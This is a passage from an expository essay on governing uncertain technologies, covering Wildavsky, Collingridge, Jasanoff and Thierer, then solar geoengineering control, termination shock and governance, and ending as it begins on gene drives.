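| Resilience | Make sure that people can detect, absorb and repair a failure |
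| Correctable decisions | Choose a technology that people can cheaply change or give up |
| Humility | Work out, with the people affected, who could be hurt and what nobody knows |
| Presumption in favour of innovation | Nothing, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow |

A developer can meet one of these demands and fail another. A huge chemical plant may have cost so much that nobody would close it after discovering a mistake, even if the emergency services nearby are superb. The owner of a small, cheap plant could close it easily but may never have talked to the people living next to it.

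### Wildavsky and the search for safety

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend learning from mistakes. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that nobody can know how a new thing will turn out, so the demand would stop everything new and would have ruled out the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, he wrote, but people have to build them to learn how to improve the second generation.

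He developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually through a central authority. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and learning from them. His case for resilience goes roughly as follows:

1. People cannot tell in advance which of the many dangers they can imagine are real.
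2. The same things often cause harm and protect against it, so banning something also removes the protection.
3. People find out how the harm and the protection compare mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes.
4. Whatever they spend on preventing imaginary dangers is not available for dealing with real ones.
5. When they cannot predict well, they should therefore allow many small trials and build up resources that would help in any emergency.

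Tap water is an example of the second step. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky note in an Econlib encyclopedia entry that the chlorine in it forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, and put the risk at roughly 0.01 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Typhoid, which chlorine helps prevent, killed nearly 27 in every 100,000 Americans each year at the start of the twentieth century. A rule against adding anything harmful to the water would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

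The resources in the last step include wealth, knowledge, communications and competent organisations. They help against dangers that nobody has identified, whereas a specific safeguard works only against the danger it was built for. Wildavsky summed up part of this as "richer is safer". *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed tens of thousands by his count (other estimates are around 10,000 or lower). Wealth explains only part of the difference. The Managua earthquake struck almost beneath the city centre, and Los Angeles had building codes that California had tightened after an earlier earthquake. A rich city can more easily afford such codes, but they are a form of anticipation rather than resilience.

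Wildavsky's broader evidence has the same problem. American infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 births in 1900 to 7 in 2002, while industry kept introducing new hazards. Wildavsky concluded from trends like this that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, replied that much of the improvement came from scientists discovering hazards and governments monitoring public health, which involved more anticipation than Wildavsky's policies seemed to allow. The typhoid figures support Short, since deaths fell by almost three quarters between the first years of the century and the early 1920s, before antibiotics, as cities began to filter and chlorinate their water. Wealth helped pay for this, but the cities also had to decide to prevent a known danger.

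Wildavsky accepted anticipation in some cases. According to Short, he preferred it when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, as they could with typhoid. If either condition is missing, he favoured more resilience and less anticipation, because a precaution against a poorly understood danger may do more harm than good. He also did not think resilience was enough for every problem. In 1979 he wanted the United States to keep several sources of energy, so that an unexpected problem with one would not leave the country helpless. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

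### Planning for failure in law

Wildavsky expected markets to produce most of the resilience, whereas Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, want laws to require some of it. They divide the ways of governing a technology into those that apply before harm (risk analysis and precaution) and those that apply afterwards (liability and resilience).

Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. It doesn't depend on predictions, but it often fails with new technologies. Suppose carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes that manufacturers use to strengthen materials, damage a worker's lungs. He may not know which company made them, and too few studies exist to convince a court that nanotubes caused his illness. If the illness takes decades to appear, the company may have closed by then. Even if his claim succeeds, the money won't restore his health.

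Resilience measures reduce the harm itself. Governments or developers have to arrange them in advance, although most take effect only after something has gone wrong.

| Measure | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale | Find harm early | Surveillance of medicines and medical devices |
| Power to recall a product | Stop harm from spreading | Recall of dangerous medicines |
| Bond or compulsory insurance | Have money ready for repairs | Hazardous waste sites in the United States |
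| Stockpile | Have supplies ready | The American reserve of emergency medicines |
| Kill switch | Disable the technology | Bacteria engineered to die outside the laboratory |
| Expiry date on rules | Force regulators to think again | Rules that lapse after five years unless renewed |

Some resilience measures are less dependable than they look. Kill switches for bacteria had not been shown to work in real environments when Marchant and Stevens wrote. A developer may also avoid preparing for a failure because doing so would mean admitting that failure is possible. Japan's nuclear industry apparently did not keep robots that could enter highly radioactive areas because it feared the public would see them as a sign that the plants were unsafe.

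Regulators also need the legal power to act on what they learn. Marchant and Stevens point out that the US Department of Agriculture lost its authority over a genetically modified crop once it had approved it. This probably made officials too strict beforehand, since they could not correct a mistake later. Major American regulations often take six to eight years to write, and changing them can take just as long. Regular reviews can help, but they do not always strengthen protection. In 1990 California set a rule that zero-emission cars must make up 2% of large manufacturers' sales in 1998 and 10% in 2003. It reviewed the programme every two years and eventually relaxed it.

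### Collingridge's remedy

Preparing for failure does little good if a technology has become too expensive to change. Collingridge therefore wanted decision-makers to consider how easily they could correct a choice as well as how good it looked. His criteria, as Genus and Stirling describe them, come down to a few questions:

- How much worse off will people be if the choice is mistaken?
- How long will it take to discover the mistake and put it right?
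- How much will the remedy cost?
- How much of the money will already be spent and impossible to recover?
- Will other options still be available?

He generally preferred many small units to one large one, even though large units are often cheaper to run. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start one large power station now for $2 billion, or build up to ten small ones as demand grows, for $250 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $500 million more. If demand grows by only 400 megawatts, the company can stop after four small stations and save $1 billion. Ignoring any value in spare capacity, the small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of this shortfall is more than one in three.

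Nuclear power was one of his main examples of an inflexible technology, along with large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the space shuttle. A nuclear station takes many years to build, costs a great deal before it produces anything, and depends on specialised infrastructure. So a company that has made a mistake learns of it late and can recover little of its money.

Collingridge also thought energy planners could fail to notice their mistakes because of what he called the "hedging circle". They fear a shortage, so they make a high forecast of demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more, so the forecast appears to have been right. The planners never find out whether people would have managed just as well with fewer stations and better insulation.

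His criteria are better at limiting financial losses than at ensuring safety. Ten small stations of the same design could all have the same dangerous fault, so small units protect against such faults only if they differ from one another or if engineers test one before building the rest. A technology's effects can also be impossible to undo even when the technology is easy to stop using, as with CFCs. A developer would therefore need to apply the criteria separately to the technology and to its effects.

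Genus and Stirling admire much in Collingridge, particularly his insistence that people will make mistakes and should keep examining old technologies as well as new ones. They criticise him for not saying how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them real influence. Collingridge thought that trial and error needed cooperation between groups that share power and each have a veto. The vetoes would protect minorities, but they would also let a single mistaken group block a useful change, including the correction of an earlier mistake. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require large and rapid ones. Small steps can add up to a big change, but perhaps not soon enough.

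### Humility about who could be hurt

In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, argued that methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis could make experts overconfident, because these methods leave out whatever falls outside their assumptions. She wanted to supplement them with questions about framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. British asbestos policy illustrates all four.

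- **Framing:** What problem are people trying to solve? British officials treated asbestos in 1931 mainly as a matter of dust in factories, so their rules left out most of the workers who installed it in ships and buildings.
- **Vulnerability:** Who is likely to be hurt, and why those people? Some women fell ill after washing their husbands' dusty work clothes. An official who thought only about jobs would have missed them.
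- **Distribution:** Who benefits and who pays? Owners and customers gained from a cheap material, while workers and their families bore most of the harm.
- **Learning:** How will people interpret what happens? Continuing illness could mean that factories needed better ventilation or that they should stop using asbestos. Factory owners and sick workers had reasons to prefer different answers.

The last question exposes a weakness in any policy of trial and error. People do not automatically learn from a mistake, because they may disagree about whether there was one. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose work came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, evidence of harm can accumulate without changing policy. Jasanoff wanted ordinary citizens to help interpret the evidence partly because they may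 notice what specialists have been trained to ignore.

Her questions give a regulator better information but do not determine the decision. Two governments could answer all four the same way and still disagree about whether to ban a product. Consultation can also be a formality. Genus and Stirling say that institutions have not yet put her principles for early public involvement into effective practice.

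### A presumption in favour of innovation

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary one. He thought that people's freedom to innovate was valuable to humanity and that anyone who wanted to restrict it should carry the burden of proof. He also thought decision-makers should count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as a technology's direct harms, and keep any restriction proportionate to the danger.

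Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar position under the name "permissionless innovation". Marchant and Stevens quote him as arguing that people should generally be free to experiment unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will cause serious harm, and that other problems can be dealt with if they appear.

Marchant and Stevens regard resilience as a useful backstop for Thierer's default. Under that default, a company may release a product without monitoring it, insuring it or planning a recall, whereas a law based on resilience could require all three. The default also depends heavily on what counts as compelling, just as the Wingspread Statement depends on what counts as proof of safety. Du Pont's promise to stop making CFCs if credible evidence of harm appeared similarly left open what would count as credible.

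Thierer, on the blog Technology Liberation Front, reads Collingridge's dilemma as an implicit argument for controlling technologies early, in the spirit of the precautionary principle. He replies that societies adapt to new technologies and "muddle through", as they have many times before. Collingridge would have agreed with more of this than Thierer suggests. He took much of his thinking from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose best-known article described government by small adjustments as "muddling through". But Collingridge did not think people could muddle through with every technology, and he wanted them to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps.

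### When the first error is ruinous

Trial and error works only if enough people survive an error to learn from it. Engineers could correct the design of the Comet airliner because its crashes killed only the people on board. Wildavsky wanted people to meet the unknown "in small doses", as a doctor might test a new drug on a few volunteers. This can't be done reliably with a microbe that multiplies by itself, because a small release may grow into a large one.

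Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a society were so fragile that the slightest error might spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky allowed for guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and in *Searching for Safety* he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

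The concession does not fit easily with his rule for choosing between the strategies. Under that rule, people rely on resilience when they can't predict a danger or don't know how to prevent it. But a poorly understood danger can also be ruinous, and then resilience offers no protection either. Wildavsky could reply that nobody knows what to guard against, and that trying to prevent every imaginable disaster would waste the resources people need for real ones. That is a good reason not to spend heavily on vague fears, but a weaker reason to release a particular organism that spreads by itself and that nobody could recall. A regulator can see that any mistake with it would be hard to reverse, even if she can't say what the mistake will be.

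Marchant and Stevens make the exception more explicit, arguing that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Their example is research that makes flu viruses more contagious or more deadly. It may help scientists prepare for a natural pandemic, but an escaped virus could be catastrophic, so Marchant and Stevens would allow the research only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. They favoured resilience for artificial intelligence because in 2017 they considered the danger of its destroying humanity "diffuse and distant". Some later writers who regard AI as a normal technology also favour resilience, but by Marchant and Stevens's reasoning, a technology should be treated with precaution if evidence that it could cause irreversible harm becomes stronger.

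Collingridge's approach is the strictest of the four when a mistake could be ruinous. Such a mistake would do enormous harm that nobody could undo, so a technology that could cause one fails his criteria however much it promises. He would often agree with a supporter of precaution, though for a different reason. He objects to mistakes that can't be reversed, whether or not anyone has described a plausible route to disaster. Like maximin, his approach would need a plausibility test to avoid ruling out many harmless technologies.

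Jasanoff's questions would help people notice that an error might be irreversible, but would not require them to stop. Thierer's default is the least suited to such cases. He would restrict a technology once someone had made a compelling case, but the most compelling evidence of a new and ruinous danger may be the disaster itself. More's principle allows strong restrictions where the possible loss is very large, but puts the burden of proof on the people with the least evidence.

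Some defenders of innovation deny that ruin is a realistic concern. In an essay for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to enhancing humans with technology, Steve Fuller argues that people lack the power to destroy all of humanity and are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. He offers little evidence for either claim. Even if both are true, they set a very low standard. Humanity might recover from the nuclear war Fuller discusses, which kills between a quarter and half of the world's population, but the survivors would be unlikely to see it as an ordinary part of learning.

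### Building defences first

If people could not survive an error today, they may be able to develop protections against it before anyone takes the risk. This is the appeal of differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea, "defensive acceleration", in 2023. He wants developers to focus on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters that remove germs, faster vaccines and more secure software. He also prefers defences that do not put one authority in charge of everyone, which would avoid some of the dangers of the global surveillance Bostrom discusses.

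What matters is whether the defence is ready before the danger arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 2% chance of appearing each year, and a defence against it will take ten years to develop. The chance that the danger comes first is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If more funding halves the development time, the chance falls to about 10%. Halving the annual probability that the danger appears has nearly the same effect. Doing both reduces the chance to about 5%. A government can therefore lower the risk a good deal by funding protective research, even if it cannot stop the dangerous work completely.

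But building defences requires knowing roughly what to defend against. In 1930, nobody knew that chemicals used in refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, so nobody would have funded research into protecting it. General defences such as clean indoor air help against many diseases, including unknown ones, but may not help against other kinds of danger. Work on defences can also create the danger it is meant to prevent, as with the flu research that worries Marchant and Stevens. Similarly, it would be hard to prove that a treatment stops mirror bacteria without making some to test it on.

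Fuller favours preparing to rebuild after a disaster. He takes the idea from Herman Kahn, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, who wanted Americans to develop the technologies they would need the day after a nuclear war. Such work can be valuable even if the disaster never happens, and Fuller credits it with the internet, which he says was meant to keep communications working after an attack. That account is at best partly right. RAND studied networks that could survive an attack, but the builders of the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to let researchers share computers. Tools for rebuilding also can't help the people killed in a disaster, whom a good defence might have saved.

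### Who bears the errors

A whole society may learn from an error that kills a few of its members. Wildavsky called this the "rule of sacrifice": the stability of the whole depends on letting some parts take risks and fail. This is easy to accept when investors lose money on a bad product, because they chose the risk and hoped to profit. It is harder to accept when an accident at a chemical plant harms its neighbours, who may have had no choice about the risk and may gain little from the plant.

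Short objects that Wildavsky considers total benefits and harms but says little about who receives them. People who fear being injured by others' mistakes are unlikely to find comfort in vague future benefits. Requiring developers to post a bond or buy insurance would meet part of this objection, because money would be available even if a developer went bankrupt. Marchant and Stevens would reserve such requirements for the most dangerous technologies, because the requirements burden small companies and favour older competitors. But money cannot compensate people who have died, and paying victims does not mean they agreed to the risk.

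Wildavsky answers that prevention also harms people who did not agree to it. He argued in 1979 that expensive substitutes for nuclear power would hurt the poor most. *Risks in the Modern World*, from CEI, an American institute that campaigns against regulation, attributes to him the test that a safety rule must save more people than it kills. This is a reasonable minimum, but it is hard to apply when economists disagree about how many deaths a rule's costs cause. Patients who die waiting for a medicine are clearer victims of delay, but they can be difficult to count because nobody knows which of them the medicine would have saved.

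Medicines also show that regulators can sometimes protect both groups. Between 2014 and 2016 the European Medicines Agency piloted a scheme in which a company could first offer a medicine to a small group of patients with a serious need, then to more people as evidence accumulated. The agency turned down most proposals but judged the pilot a success. A German institute that evaluates treatments objected that neither the agency nor the companies had explained how they would draw reliable conclusions from patients' experience after approval. Anthony Fox, a pharmaceutical physician, replied by asking why the critics had not measured the harm delay does to patients.

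Both complaints seem fair. Early access is hard to justify if nobody learns from it, and critics should take into account the patients who go without the medicine. But a patient can decide for herself whether to take an uncertain medicine, and other people can wait for the results. A farmer who releases a self-spreading microbe makes that decision for his neighbours as well, so his consent is not enough.

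## Systems that act on the whole planet: solar geoengineering and gene drives

The neighbours of a farmer who releases a self-spreading microbe might be able to move away or take him to court, but some technologies would leave people with neither option. A government that cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight would change the weather in every country. Mosquitoes released by a laboratory with a gene designed to spread would cross borders whether or not the countries on the other side had agreed.

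### What makes a system planetary

A planetary-scale system is a technology that in effect has only one instance, affects everyone, and cannot be fully tested below full scale. CFCs became such a system by accident, while solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would be deliberately designed as one.

Solar geoengineering would alter the only climate there is, so people could not try out one global temperature while keeping another in reserve, and no country could opt out. There would be no untreated Earth for comparison, so if a drought followed, nobody could be certain whether the cooling had caused it. Results would come slowly because the oceans take decades or longer to respond. People could learn little from a small trial, because its cooling would be too faint to distinguish from ordinary weather and reflective particles behave differently in large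 quantities.

| Feature | Problem for precaution | Problem for control | Problem for accepting limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | A mistake affects everything at once, but so does a mistaken refusal | Rivals who want different settings have to share one | People cannot spread the risk over several designs |
| No control group | Developers can never show that they caused no harm | Operators cannot easily separate their own effects from chance | People may disagree about whether anything has failed |
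| Slow feedback | A short delay teaches little | Corrections arrive late | An error can grow for decades before anyone notices it |
| No opting out | One country's caution does not protect it | Operators need authority over people who never agreed | Those who bear the errors cannot leave |
| No full test | Proof of safety is unavailable in advance | Operators must rely on models | Small doses do not reveal the effects of large ones |

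Greenhouse gas emissions have all these features too. People who refuse solar geoengineering are therefore still part of a planetary experiment, so it is hard to say which choice is more cautious.

### Adjusting the temperature every year

In the best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it turns into tiny reflective droplets. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put up to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so. The droplets soon fall out, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumes that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and then $12.5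 billion a year, which a large country could afford. The method leaves carbon dioxide in the air, so it would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic.

Whether anyone could steer such a system is partly an engineering question. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues tested this in a detailed climate model in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives* (2017). They assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions from 2020 to 2099, which would have warmed the simulated world by nearly 5°C without geoengineering. They aimed to hold three things at their 2020 levels: the average global temperature, the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. Earlier simulations that injected particles only in the tropics tended to leave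 the poles too warm and cool the north more than the south.

The simulated operator could change the amount of sulphur dioxide at four latitudes, 15° and 30° north and south. Each year a program started from a forecast of how many particles it would need and then corrected the forecast according to the latest temperatures. For the global average, the correction was

correction = 0.028 × (this year's error) + 0.028 × (sum of all errors so far)

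The errors are in degrees, and the correction is in units of optical depth, which measures how much light the particles block. If the world has been 0.2°C too warm for three years, the current error is 0.2 and the error added up over those years is 0.6, so the correction is 0.028 × 0.2 + 0.028 × 0.6, or about 0.022. By the researchers' estimates, that would cool the world by about another 0.12°C and take about 1.8 million more tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The second term keeps increasing the correction for as long as the world stays too warm, even slightly. Without it, the temperature could settle just above the target.

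The program met all three targets. Over the 80 years the typical error was 0.19°C for the global average and 0.06°C and 0.04°C for the other two. The program's yearly corrections made up for forecasts that greatly overestimated how much sulphur dioxide the southern hemisphere would need. The researchers had based those forecasts on ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool down. In the last year the program injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, at least two and a half times as much as the Pinatubo eruption released.

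Other parts of the climate changed anyway. Particles can reflect sunlight only when the sun is shining, so the Arctic was too cold in summer and too warm in winter. Global rainfall was lower than in 2020. An operator with four settings cannot fix everything, as Ashby's law of requisite variety would predict. Kravitz and colleagues say that other targets might need more latitudes, different seasons or different materials.

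A single simulation could not show which of the remaining regional changes were due to chance. A team led by Simone Tilmes therefore repeated the experiment 20 times from slightly different starting conditions, again holding the three temperatures close to their targets. In 2019, Isla Simpson and her colleagues used these runs to study rainfall. In most regions that got less rain, the injections still prevented most of the soil drying that warming would have caused. India was an exception. Its soils became drier than today's, and the monsoon failed about twice as often. India would therefore have good reason to object even if the controller met every temperature target.

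The simulations raise two kinds of doubt, the first of them scientific. Kravitz and colleagues designed and tested their program in the same model, so the test could not reveal errors in the model. The model had reproduced the particles from Pinatubo's eruption well, but by the end of the century the simulated haze was more than twice as thick as Pinatubo's at its peak. The researchers doubt that anyone could check a model at such levels before using the technology. Their program also had approximate information about how emissions would rise, which a real operator would not have.

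The other kind of doubt is political. The simulation covered 80 years but did not include wars, funding shortages or disputes over the target temperature. Kravitz and colleagues say that choosing the targets is a task they are "not qualified to undertake". Russia might prefer a warmer world than India would. A government that disliked the chosen temperature might try to counteract the cooling, for example by releasing a gas that warms the planet. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, argue that this ability might deter a country from acting alone but might also destabilise relations between governments.

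A lone actor may be less of a danger than the low price of solar geoengineering suggests. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This fits Parker and Irvine's account, in which substantial cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, and other governments would notice them. Powerful states are a more serious concern. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of strategic advantage, while governance lags behind.

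### The case for non-use

Frank Biermann, a Dutch-based political scientist, and his co-authors argued in 2022 that governments should agree never to use solar geoengineering. Their case goes roughly as follows:

1. The effects would differ between regions, and nobody can fully know them before deployment.
2. No existing institution could decide fairly on the world's temperature and keep control of the system for generations.
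3. The hope of a cheap fix gives governments and companies an excuse to put off cutting emissions.
4. Governments should therefore promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, patent it or allow outdoor experiments.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Hundreds of academics have signed an open letter in support, according to NoGeoingegneria's *SEMPRE PIÙ UFFICIALE*, an Italian translation of an MIT Technology Review article. Aarti Gupta of Wageningen University, one of the initiative's organisers, says in the article that the most important questions are not technical. If she is right, research could not remove the objection, because even a perfect forecast of the monsoon would not settle who should be allowed to change it.

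The third premise is harder to assess. In an experiment by Christine Merk and her colleagues, Germans who were told about aerosol injection bought more carbon offsets than those who were not, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. But oil companies and governments may respond differently, and this kind of experiment cannot test how they would.

The main objection to non-use is that warming is itself the catastrophe to avoid. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* reports that the UN Environment Programme expects the world to pass 1.5°C of warming within a few years and says warming may peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. Cutting emissions slows warming but does not quickly cool the planet, whereas particles could cool it within a year or two. In *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), the physicist David Keith says that 25 years of research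 have found few significant new risks, and that the harms look small compared with the benefits. He limits this claim to fairly small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, and acknowledges legitimate worries about governance.

*Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that UNEP reached a very different conclusion that September, finding that current evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. They disagree partly because Keith mainly compared physical harms and benefits, while UNEP also gave weight to social consequences and the lack of any global system of governance. Keith could be right about the physical harms and benefits without having answered UNEP's other concerns.

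Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle applies here, because either choice could end in catastrophe. Maximin does not obviously favour cooling. If people masked several degrees of warming and then had to stop, the warming they had avoided would arrive much more quickly. But cooling might prevent irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which may be the worst outcomes of refusing it.

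The case against deploying solar geoengineering now seems strong, because nobody has the authority or the tested models to run it. A ban on small outdoor experiments is harder to defend, since releasing a few kilograms of material does no detectable harm, and waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. Supporters of a ban worry less about the particles than about creating a profession, a set of patents and an industry that will push for deployment. Collingridge would have taken that worry seriously. But a ban would leave governments less able to judge the technology if another country began to use it.

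### Termination shock

Particles mask the warming caused by greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If people used the particles to mask a lot of warming and then stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would otherwise have reached. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

SESYNC's *Geoengineering Could Have Animals Running for Their Lives* describes a study of how solar geoengineering could affect wildlife. The ecologist Christopher Trisos and his colleagues used simulations from several climate models in which injections of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year begin in 2020 and stop abruptly in 2070. They calculated how fast a species would have to move to stay at the temperature it is used to. In the decade after the injections stopped, the typical speed needed was 10.4 km a year on land and 12.8 km a year in the ocean. The speed on land was nearly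 three times that needed under warming without geoengineering, and faster than the average dispersal speed of 93% of the mammal species they checked in the Americas.

Trisos told SESYNC that such a sudden start and stop may not be likely, though political turmoil could force one. *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a commentary by one of the researchers, adds that the study does not show that every scheme would harm wildlife, and that cooling could help some ecosystems threatened by heat. The study shows how bad sudden termination could be, but does not estimate how likely it is.

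Parker and Irvine examined how likely a shock is. They point out that for a shock to occur, the cooling must be large, end suddenly and stay off for a long time. They note that about half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years of a sudden change, so people could mask about 0.4°C and stop suddenly while keeping the extra warming below 0.2°C in a decade. If people masked more, they could avoid a shock by phasing the injections out over 50 years for each degree. That would take more than two centuries in the simulation by Kravitz and colleagues, which masked nearly 5°C by 2099.

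As for how long the cooling would have to stay off, the particles do not vanish when the aircraft stop flying. The fraction left after *t* years is roughly

e^(−*t*)

so 92% remain after a month, and it takes more than eight months for half of them to disappear. The air and oceans also need time to warm up. If operators resumed injections within a few months, there would be little extra warming. Parker and Irvine therefore recommend keeping spare aircraft, spreading airfields around the world and guarding them. With these precautions, and with an agreement among a few powerful countries, they think the system would survive everything but the most extreme catastrophes. McSweeney (2018), in *Solar geoengineering*, reports their view that earlier writers had "significantly overestimated" the risk.

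McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that these measures are simple only if countries go on trusting one another for decades or even centuries. Spreading the system around the world might make it more fragile, if one country makes the aircraft, another the nozzles and a third the sulphur compounds. Spare fleets could also set off an arms race. A government with its own fleet would have a motive to sabotage the shared system, since it could then take control of the world's temperature. And governments might not restart the system even if they could afford to, just as they have failed to make many emission cuts they could afford. She concludes that planners should begin with the worst cases, whereas Parker and Irvine think that studying only worst cases cannot lead to useful policy.

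Engineering could answer some of her objections. Each region could have a complete fleet with its own supplies, so that losing one would not stop the rest. But more governments could then set the temperature by themselves, which strengthens her political objection. The sabotage she describes seems less likely, because the saboteur's own country would suffer if its replacement failed. A more ordinary danger is that a large war or a pandemic could halt several fleets at once, as a flood can disable all the backup generators at a nuclear plant. People would then suffer rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it.

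The amount of cooling matters most in this dispute. A programme that masks 0.3°C creates little danger of a shock, even if its operators are unreliable. But if emissions continue, the operators will face pressure to mask a little more each year, and the more they mask, the more dangerous stopping will become. This is an unusually dangerous form of Collingridge's dilemma because the climate, as well as the economy, comes to depend on the technology.

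### Engineering the Earth with care

Braden Allenby, an American engineer, began to argue in the late 1990s that people were already managing the Earth through farming, cities and industry, mostly without admitting it. He wanted them to do it more competently and proposed a set of principles for what he called Earth systems engineering and management. Several of them apply directly to aerosol injection:

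- Intervene only when necessary, and no more than necessary.
- Decide beforehand what should happen and how to measure it.
- Prefer changes that are small and reversible.
- Expect new effects to appear as the scale increases.
- Treat the engineer as part of the system, because nobody can control it from outside.
- Build for resilience as well as adding backups.

A programme that followed these principles would start far below the 0.4°C threshold, publish its targets and grow only after years of measurement. If the results were bad, it would stop while stopping was still safe. The principles are weaker on politics, because they call for open discussion with the people affected but include no way to resolve a disagreement between India and Russia. They also cannot make a large programme reversible. Allenby himself has criticised geoengineering proposals for treating a complicated social problem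 as though it needed only one technical fix.

The British geographer Mike Hulme rejects the idea of a global thermostat. In *Can Science Fix Climate Change?* (2014) he calls aerosol injection undesirable, ungovernable and unreliable. He considers it undesirable because people live with local weather, which can change even if the average global temperature is held steady. He considers it ungovernable because there is no legitimate way to decide who sets the temperature, and unreliable because the side effects cannot all be known.

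The simulations partly support Hulme's first point, because holding three temperatures steady left India with a worse monsoon. But it also kept most regions closer to their present climate than unchecked warming did, so imperfect control of temperature may still be better for most people than none. His second point is harder to answer, though it also applies to emissions, since nobody legitimately decided to warm the world either. Hulme would prefer to develop cheaper clean energy, cut short-lived pollutants such as soot, and prepare people better for extreme weather. All are worth doing anyway, but they may not be enough if warming heads towards the upper end of UNEP's range.

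### Research, companies and bans in late 2026

Nobody is deliberately cooling the planet yet. The American start-up Make Sunsets has released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sold "cooling credits", but Mathur cites only about 0.1 tonnes released by spring 2025. Stardust Solutions, which raised $60 million from investors in 2025, is developing its own reflective particle. A company like this makes money only if governments eventually buy its product, so it has a financial interest in the still unsettled question of whether to use solar geoengineering.

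Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, a planned outdoor solar geoengineering experiment, but Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending about £57 million on a programme that includes small outdoor trials. Reflective, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, has published a plan for the experiments and equipment it thinks governments would need before making a decision. The article that NoGeoingegneria translated puts the cost at about $370 million over ten years if researchers coordinate their work, and nearly $1.4 billion over twenty if they don't. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, November 2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Privacy can make such discussions easier, but it doesn't resolve Gupta's question of who decides.

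Legal restrictions are patchy. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans, though some support came from people who wrongly believe that aircraft are already spraying chemicals on them. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity made a non-binding request that governments avoid geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small-scale research. The United States never joined the convention.

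Governments are not close to a treaty on solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, they could not agree even on a Swiss proposal for an expert group to study the subject. African environment ministers have called for a non-use agreement, while other governments want to keep the option open. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) offers European policymakers four scenarios for 2036 to test their plans against, on the assumption that they may have to decide about aerosol injection under political, commercial and geopolitical pressure.

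Detection has made more progress. The European Union has invited bids for €35 million of work on spotting solar geoengineering, tracing where it came from and measuring its effects. Supporters of a ban and supporters of controlled use both need this ability, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether someone was breaking the rules. Detecting the aircraft and particles should be fairly easy, at least if the programme is large, but proving that it caused a particular drought will be much harder.

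### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population even if it gives the animals no advantage. Normally, a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to half of its offspring. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains that a drive can raise this to more than 90%. In the most common design, the drive carries instructions for an enzyme that cuts DNA. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the enzyme cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the mosquito then has two copies to pass on.

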